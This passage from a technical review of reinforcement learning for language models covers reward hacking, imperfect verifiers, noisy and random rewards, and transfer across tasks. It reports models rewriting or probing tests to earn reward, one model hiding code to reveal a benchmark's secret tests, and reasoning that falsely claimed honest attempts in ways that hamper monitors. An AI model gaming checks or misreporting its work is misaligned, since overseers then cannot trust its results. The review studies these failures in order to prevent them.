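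Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the onset of hacking in programming problems on a much larger scale, with 325 runs of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could supply its own testing function and earn full reward if that function passed. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. Here a higher starting rate of hacking didn't always mean an earlier onset, and repeats of the same recipe could reach onset at quite different steps.

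Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't model the neural network. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, and then does the following at each simulated step:

1. It picks the problems that the recipe would train on next.
2. It draws imaginary rollouts from the current probabilities.
3. It scores them against one another, much as GRPO would.
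4. It adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems, using strengths that the researchers fitted to real runs.

Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times. After being fitted to ten runs of the 0.6B model, the simulation predicted onset times for eight 4B recipes, which differed in learning rate, number of rollouts and order of problems. The median prediction was wrong by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict another five gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much luck affects the timing.

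Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which makes both figures slightly lower. This is probably because the recipe's runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so SimHack's advantage remains.

The method needs more compute than the reference runs alone. The ten runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the 4B model. The researchers also sampled about a million rollouts from the 4B model to estimate its starting behaviour, roughly as many as 20 ordinary training runs produce.

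SimHack's main limitation is that it needs a known loophole, a program that detects its use, and earlier runs on the same problems. It can't forecast a hack that only a more capable model would discover. Still, it shows that even when the onset of hacking is erratic, its distribution can be predictable, which is enough to compare training recipes. For example, using more rollouts per problem could make hacking start sooner, because the model would have more chances to find the loophole. Cheng, Xie and colleagues had found that more rollouts per problem worked better at high budgets, but the answers in their experiments were harder to fake.

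### When a leaky test suite did little harm

Imperfect rewards don't always lead to runaway hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used a standard set of Python problems whose original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. One group of runs trained on those tests, and an otherwise identical group on a replacement set of about 105 per problem. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

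After 400 steps, the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained on the weak tests on held-out problems, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the inflation was there from the start and didn't grow. An audit of 2,821 rollouts that the weak tests accepted and the stronger tests rejected found that just under half were definitely wrong. The rest included programs that failed because of faults in the stronger tests.

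Zhang's results probably differ from Countdown-Code's because Zhang's wrong programs were ordinary mistakes that the untrained models already made, and each passed the tests for one problem. In Countdown-Code, rewriting the test works on every puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on other puzzles. Zhang's models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and might not have found a general trick even if there had been one.

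Reward hacking can be hard to produce even deliberately. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, RL on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily generalise hacking from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily.

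### What hacking does to measured returns

A training curve can look healthy even when the model is hacking its reward. In Countdown-Code, the reward climbed while honest performance collapsed. A curve fitted to the reward could therefore have forecast the reward accurately without predicting how well the model would do arithmetic, which was the skill training was meant to improve.

The same problem can affect evaluations after training. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another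 it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which can underrate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its best rivals on software and research tasks.

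Suppose an earlier version of the model never cheated and had a time horizon of 10 hours. If further training then produced METR's results, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.13 or by a factor of more than 27, depending on the scoring rule. Careful curve-fitting can't resolve a disagreement that large. METR's test doesn't show how much of the cheating came from RL, since the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect it.

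The problem should be easier to study when researchers plant the loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for agents that work through a computer's command line, so software can flag every use of a planted loophole without help from a human or another model.

### Better verifiers

The most direct remedy is a more accurate verifier, which can change whether performance keeps improving or peaks and declines. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models to grade medical answers against a list of criteria during training. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as grader, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, performance was still improving at the last checkpoint, although this grader also gave credit for some criteria that a panel of reference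 judges marked as unmet.

Sometimes a better check removes the hack entirely. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports that training with the original check on the train puzzles produced shortcuts, and that also testing the model's answers on structurally equivalent puzzles eliminated them. An answer that just lists the original trains fails on the equivalent puzzles, while a genuine rule still works.

Developers can also look for faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, or feeding a verifier many unusual outputs to find ones it wrongly accepts. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and checked which ones passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This audit took little compute and predicted fairly well on which problems the model would later receive undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. It did not predict that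 the overall harm would be so small.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a different task. Their 4B model had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. Each policy was a small program, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features of the situation had determined the decision and score the explanations against them. Training on this exact score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

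They then rewarded the model for citing enough features to guarantee the decision, with no deduction for irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The reward reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. Before training, the researchers had tested this verifier on pairs of explanations and found that it ranked the worse one higher 21% of the time. That test, along with a check on whether the verifier scored too high or too low and a short pilot run, predicted what kind of failure each verifier would cause. The size of the damage varied between set-ups, and five preregistered attempts to explain it failed.

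Stricter rules can also backfire. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", using "silver" violated the stated task, yet the model adopted the word more readily. The ban made the visible reward so hard to improve that it competed less with the secret one.

Developers can also penalise hacks that a program can detect. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. All three penalties brought the hacking rate of their worst model below 20% and let its honest performance recover, and larger penalties worked better. Instructions not to touch the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter wording reduced honest performance to zero.

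A partial penalty may not discourage hacking under GRPO, the algorithm they used. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight hacks the test and the other seven fail. Ignoring a small reward for formatting, if the hack earns 0.25 and the failures earn nothing, the hack's advantage is +2.65, the same as with a full reward of 1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The penalty helps only when the group also contains an honest success, so it should work worst on problems the model can't yet solve.

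Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best in Countdown-Code. Hacking stayed near zero throughout RL, and honest performance reached about 0.78. The filtering only requires checking a fixed set of solutions once, but it wouldn't have helped the two models that learned to hack from RL alone.

### Stopping early and limiting drift

Gao's curves and the medical runs both had a best stopping point, so stopping early can preserve gains. But that point is hard to recognise while the reward is still rising. A developer needs a second measure that training doesn't optimise and that is reliable enough to distinguish a real decline from noise. Early stopping also wouldn't have helped in Zhang's runs, where the undeserved reward was present from the first steps.

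Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose orderings of the training problems that would delay reward hacking, then tested four of them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, but accuracy before it began, counting only honest solutions, was just 4.7% higher in relative terms.

A KL limit restricts how far the policy can move instead of how long it trains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how large the limit should be when the reward comes from a model trained on M comparisons. Their law for the gain in true reward is roughly

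$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is below log M, the policy can't use everything the comparisons reveal about the true reward. If K is above it, the policy has room to exploit errors in the reward model. The law fitted experiments with a 70B gold model well (R² of 0.97 to 0.99) and predicts a steady but poor return on data. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 11%.

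A KL limit is less suited to blocking a specific hack. If a behaviour starts with frequency q, the policy can come to show it every time, with no other change, while moving only log(1/q) in KL divergence from the starting policy. For "Tuesday" in the forest stories, that is about 6.4 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, Aouad's rule would allow roughly 12.6 nats, which is enough for a behaviour that began in one of 300,000 rollouts to appear in all of them. A limit tight enough to prevent that would also prevent a lot of useful learning.

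Experiments with KL penalties are not encouraging either. In Gao's runs, a penalty acted much like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. Deng's standard recipe included a small KL penalty, but hacking still came to dominate many runs. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open replication of earlier work at Anthropic, also found that models learned to hack despite a penalty. The models' written reasoning then falsely described an honest attempt at the problem, which would make the hacking harder for a monitor to catch.

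### Combining several reward models

A reward ensemble scores each rollout with several models and combines their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. This works best if the models make different mistakes. If three verifiers each accept a certain kind of wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, all three accept it only 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all three accept it 10% of the time and the ensemble is no better than one of them.

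Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation. But Gao and colleagues noted that reward models can be substantially correlated, and RL will favour the mistakes they share. Adding a third model that resembles the first two may therefore use more compute per rollout without making the reward much harder to exploit. An ensemble is more promising when its members check different things, for example when one runs hidden tests and another looks for edits to the test files.

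## How do sparse, noisy and uninformative rewards affect the gains?

A reward can hold back a training run even if the model never learns to exploit it. If the reward comes too rarely or is wrong too often, the model learns little from each rollout. Random errors mostly slow learning, while consistent errors on one kind of answer can prevent some gains. Some models also improve with rewards that carry no information, which makes it hard to tell how much a good reward contributed.

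### Scoring the answer or the steps

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps, usually with a process reward model (PRM), a network trained to judge whether each step is sound. Suppose a model gets the first nine steps of a problem right and the tenth wrong. If other rollouts in the group succeed, an outcome reward makes all ten steps less likely. A process reward can reward the first nine steps and penalise only the last.

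*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to collect and scale but sparse, and process rewards as denser but harder to collect and easier to hack. Labelling steps is slow and error-prone. According to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, about 20% of the step labels in the well-known PRM800K dataset are wrong.

Developers can score steps without labels by restarting the model after each one and counting how often it succeeds. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this takes many rollouts from each intermediate point. With ten equal steps and 16 continuations after each of the first nine, scoring one rollout takes as many tokens as 72 full rollouts. The scores are still rough. If the true chance of success after a step is 50%, an estimate from 16 continuations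 has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, which is too large to show whether the step changed the chance by 5 points.

Studies disagree on whether process rewards work better than outcome rewards. According to *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO found that process rewards worked better in mathematics. But in experiments by Agrawal that Gupta and Joshi review, using a PRM's score as the outcome reward cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71% to 31%. The drop came from reward hacking, which was avoided by using the PRM only when every rollout in a group had failed. A process reward can help most with these groups, because GRPO otherwise learns nothing from them.

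*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea. It adds process scores to the usual outcome advantage. Process reward models can rate a fluent wrong solution highly, so to limit the credit it gets, the method first subtracts the average process score of wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. When all the rollouts fail, the process scores still rank them.

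### What random errors do to the reward

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Rule-based verifiers mostly produce false negatives, such as rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

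The simplest case is a verifier that gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the answer. A right answer then earns an expected reward of 1 − e, and a wrong answer earns e. The gap between them is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

| Error rate, e | Expected reward, right answer | Expected reward, wrong answer | Gap | Rollouts needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
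| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column is a rough guide for a problem that the model solves half the time. For such a problem, random errors weaken the reward's signal without changing how much the reward varies, so an equally reliable update takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many rollouts, and therefore more compute.

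If the two error rates differ, the gap is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. On MATH-500, the gap is 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and 0.50 for the language model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how much noise makes learning fail. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, the analysis predicts that learning slows in proportion as the gap shrinks, drifts without direction when the gap is zero, and reverses when the gap is negative.

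Experiments on code generation gave similar results, except that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same gap. The final score was 20.8 without errors. With a gap of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers, the difference in advantage between an average right answer and an average wrong one falls from 3.33 to 2.95. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers, the difference falls to 1.78. In the second case, 28 of every 100 rollouts receive a reward, and 18 of those are wrong.

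### How much noise is tolerable?

Some experiments suggest that RL can tolerate a lot of noise. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though correct answers still earned 0.4 more reward on average than incorrect ones.

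The harm from reward errors also depends on how they are grouped. In Plesner's experiments on code, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards cut it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because many groups consist entirely of failures. Reversing every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so no answer gains an advantage, but reversing one reward in a group of eight gives a wrong answer an advantage of +2.65.

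In El Mansouri's experiments, random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. These runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The KL penalty can turn a delay into a permanent loss, because noise weakens the reward's pull on the model but not the penalty's pull back towards the starting point, so training settles at a lower level.

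Many of the disagreements therefore come from differences in the setup. A developer who knows only a verifier's error rate can estimate how much weaker the signal is, but can't forecast the final score.

### Errors that depend on the answer

More rollouts can average out a checker's random errors, but not the errors it makes every time. Suppose two checkers each reject 10% of right answers. One rejects them at random, so the model keeps about 90% of the signal on every problem. The other can't read intervals, so it rejects every right answer on the 10% of problems whose answer is an interval. All rollouts on those problems score zero, however many the model makes, so RL can't improve the model on them.

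Egashira and colleagues saw such a plateau in arithmetic experiments when false negatives covered a whole domain. Sometimes the model learns to avoid the checker's errors. When their checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese instead.

Consistent false positives are more dangerous because the model can learn to hack its reward (see the previous section). In the same experiments, pass@1 was 0.6% after training with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python", against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

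Wrong answer keys do more damage when the wrong answers are plausible. If the right answer is 17 and the key has 4,032, no rollout will match it, and the problem only wastes compute. If the key has 16, a common slip earns a reward and becomes more likely. Zhu's experiments used wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Making 10% of the labels wrong lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points, and making all of them wrong lowered it by 9.8. The model's pass@k also fell below its starting level for every k above 1.

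Better verifiers have given modest gains. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a small language model rechecked answers that the rules had rejected, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points. Another study used a much more accurate verifier throughout and gained only 0.8 points over a standard rule-based checker.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a rule-based checker, uses a lightweight language model to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers, and adjusts the updates to compensate. With real verifiers, this adjustment added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule-based reward. It failed on Zhu's labels, even with the true error rates, because it assumes errors don't depend on the question.

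### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Audits of two coding benchmarks show how often their tests are faulty. The benchmarks are used for evaluation rather than training, but they have the same kind of verifier as RL on code. The model changes the code of a real software project to complete a task, and a test suite checks whether the change works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. Of these tasks, 59.4% had material problems, and 35.5% had tests so narrow that they could reject working solutions. The audited tasks are not a representative sample, since models are more likely to fail broken tasks. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have material problems.

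OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation in July, when it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, including some whose tests required the exact class names used in the original code. The estimates are close enough to suggest the problem is real, though deciding what counts as broken takes some judgement.

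Faulty tests can make the return on training look smaller than it is. Suppose the tests for 30% of tasks reject every honest solution, and training raises a model's success rate on the other tasks from 60% to 80%. Its benchmark score would rise only from 42% to 56%.

Tests can also accept incorrect solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect change that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

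Nobody can read the error rate of a training environment from these audits, because its developers may have filtered the tasks.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a standard set of mathematics problems and varied only the rule for earning a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain (percentage points) |
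|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Changing the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1% still gave gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With no rewards, the model didn't change.

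The effect depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with most of the rewards, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. The effect also depended on the benchmark. Ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

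### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues suggest that RL made the model use a helpful habit from pretraining more often. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, the increase in code use would explain about 10 points of the 21.4-point gain.

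They also tested the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. But writing code can't be the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before when they rewarded incorrect answers only if they contained no Python.

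A random reward favours no answer on average, so something else has to push the model towards its existing habits. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping does this. With random rewards and a clipping setting of 0.2, clipping pushes a token's probability back down once it has risen by more than 20%, and back up once it has fallen by more than 20%. For a token that starts at 50%, these thresholds are 60% and 40%. A token that starts at 85% would have to exceed 102% to be pushed down, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up and likely tokens tend to become more likely.

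Results from Oertell, Zhan and colleagues partly fit this account. With random rewards, two simpler algorithms left performance flat, while GRPO and the related PPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a toy problem unrelated to language, GRPO also favoured choices that were already likely.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree that clipping causes the gains. When they repeated the Qwen experiment, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the update was at most about a seventeenth of the main term. Runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gain without clipping, but they had also found that such runs could improve or get worse by chance, so a few runs can't show whether clipping causes the gains.

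### The contamination objection

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

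They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which the model couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

Part of the original gain also came from a low starting score. The Qwen model did much worse when given its official chat template, and much of its RL gain only brought it up to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that a trained model should at least beat what good prompting achieves without training.

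Contamination clearly affects the MATH-500 results, including Lv's finding that Qwen2.5-7B tolerates heavy noise, because that model could complete 21.2% of the truncated problems. But Wu's experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of contamination, because the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in format and in the kind of reasoning required.

Chen, Li and colleagues think the model's strength on the training problems matters more than contamination. With random rewards, they saw gains in a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and in the stronger QwQ-32B, but not similar gains in the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too. These results show that gains from random rewards aren't unique to Qwen2.5-Math and that contamination isn't enough to produce them. The gains may still require contamination, though, because the Llama model's base and its teacher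 both showed signs of contamination with MATH-500.

Their theory is less convincing. They calculate how much of the advantage due to correct answers is lost when rewards are random, and find that strong models lose less. In a group of 16 rollouts, the expected loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But accurate rewards would have given the correct answers the same total advantage, 4 and 1.75, so random rewards leave none of it on average in either case. The theory can explain why strong models have steadier curves, but not why they improve.

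*Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that the surprising results depend on whether a model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k. The mechanism is still uncertain, and there may be more than one.

A gain on one model doesn't show that the reward carried information. A developer who tested a new reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and saw a gain of 20 points might credit the reward, even though random rewards would have done as well. Training the same model with random rewards gives a baseline, and adding a second model family and a fresh benchmark makes the test stronger. These checks matter for the whole literature, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

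### Tasks without a checkable answer

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite, but the model's own majority answer can serve as the label instead. This can work better than you would expect from the quality of the labels. At the start of one run in Gupta and Joshi's review, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. If the right answer is 17 and the majority answer is 12, a rollout that answers 9 still correctly gets a reward of zero.

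The early gains from this method are a poor predictor of results in longer runs. Large-scale training on rewards that come only from the model itself eventually collapsed, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

For advice or writing, developers more often ask a language model to judge each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls to avoid, and gives each a weight. Suppose the rubric for a medical question has an essential criterion worth 5 points, an important one worth 3 and an optional one worth 1. A response that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.56, and one that also meets the optional criterion scores 0.67. A pass-or-fail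 check that required all three would give both responses zero, leaving GRPO no difference in reward to learn from.

Finer scores also give small judging errors more influence. If eight equally good responses deserve 0.56 and the judge wrongly credits one of them with the optional criterion, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

The wording of the prompt limits how good a rubric can be. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that open-ended prompts lead to vague rubrics. Simply narrowing the prompts made things worse, because the rewritten prompts referred to invented details that no model could verify. Every response then failed, which left training with no reward signal. Their method rewrites prompts into concrete scenarios based on key points from a stronger model, and keeps only those that produce informative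 differences in score.

Judges also make mistakes. In Gupta and Joshi's review, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and missed 6.8% of met ones in medicine. The figures for science were 19.8% and 4.4%. The earlier formula gives gaps of 0.83 for medicine and 0.76 for science, so random errors at those rates would slow learning only moderately. But a judge's errors are rarely random, and the share of newly credited medical criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training.

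A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but the original model when they compared the responses without it. Gupta and Joshi report that the original model was preferred on 78.4% of prompts in the comparison without the rubric. Most of the measured gains came from criteria that reward including something, such as completeness.

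## Do gains on the training tasks carry over to other tasks?

Gains often carry over to some tasks and not to others, and a forecast made on the training tasks doesn't show which. Khatri and colleagues tested their ScaleRL forecasts with in-distribution validation, using held-out problems from the same source as the training problems. Such problems can reveal that a model has memorised particular answers. But they share the training problems' format, verifier and usual solution methods, so a habit that works only under those conditions raises the validation score as much as one that works everywhere.

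### The same problems, opposite effects

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems per step. They also trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They tested all the models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them unrelated to mathematics. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

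| Benchmark | Qwen before RL | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma before RL | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
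| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on mathematics raised one model's score and lowered the other's on eight of the 14 outside benchmarks. Adding code improved Qwen's programming but made its scores on ToolUse and IFEval fall further.

Some of the reversals are too small to be reliable. Gemma lost 2.2 points on GPQA-Diamond in this test, but only 0.4 in a separate test with 1,024 attempts at each question. The two models also differ in more than family. Gemma, unlike Qwen, had already received instruction training, and it learned far less from the mathematics problems, gaining 2.0 points on MATH500 compared with Qwen's 11.9.

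Individual answers illustrate some of the losses. One ToolUse task asked for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model made a single correct call to the right tool. The trained model made the same call, then invented a continuation of the exchange with more calls, and the benchmark marked it wrong. The trained model seems to have lost the habit of stopping at the right moment without losing any knowledge. But in a fact-checking test, it accepted a false claim about which of two magazines came first, while the original model rejected it.

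Imitation training improved mathematics more than RL did, but it also caused more forgetting. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model, Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after RL on mathematics. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 outside benchmarks, and Gemma got worse on all of them.

Transfer can also work in one direction but not the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares models that were each trained in one of four domains: mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. In nine of the twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain, the trained model beat the base model. Training on mathematics improved performance in every other domain, but training in the other domains had little effect on mathematics performance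 or made it worse. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also finds that gains on other domains vary sharply with the training domain, even when each model trains on the same number of problems.

### Effects on rare solutions

Pass@1 and pass@1024 can also change in opposite directions on an outside task. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem in six benchmarks, including BoxNet, a planning task in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets. Training on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The same training lowered Gemma's pass@1 from 9.1% to 7.3% but raised its pass@1024 from 16% to 30%. Gemma solved 14 more of the 100 puzzles at least once, but it succeeded less often on the ones it could already solve.

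On MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, Qwen's pass@1 rose while its pass@1024 fell, the pattern Yue and colleagues had reported. On AIME 2025, both rose. The two AIME changes in pass@1024 are weak evidence, because each depends on two problems out of 30. On three of those four problems, one version of the model got one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts and the other got none, which could easily be chance. The BoxNet changes are much larger.

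### Reweighting strategies

Cheng and colleagues think RL mainly changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. To look for this change, they had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before mathematics training and 16 times after, and used another language model to group the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used binary search in eight answers and two other methods in the rest, while the trained model used binary search in all 16.

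About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't show that RL created those methods, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

Their theory splits each answer into a choice of strategy, z, and an answer, y, produced by carrying that strategy out:

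$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Here x is the problem and π is the policy. RL makes the strategies that earn reward on the training problems more likely. The shift spills over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents it like the training problems. In the limit of long training, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from training, a set S, and keeps them in the same proportions as before. If M is the set of strategies that work on the new problem, the chance of choosing a working one becomes

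$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where π₀ gives the probabilities before training.

Suppose training favours both finding a formula and working backwards from the goal. The new task is a puzzle that a model can solve by working backwards or by listing every case, but not by using a formula or guessing. Two models start with different habits.

| Strategy | Works on the puzzle? | Model 1 before | Model 1 after | Model 2 before | Model 2 after |
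|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a formula | No | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Working backwards | Yes | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Listing every case | Yes | 10% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Guessing | No | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Any working strategy | | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The same training helps Model 1, where it mostly replaces guessing, but harms Model 2, where it mostly replaces a method that worked. If a puzzle could be solved only by listing every case, both strategies favoured in training would fail, and both models' scores would drop to zero.

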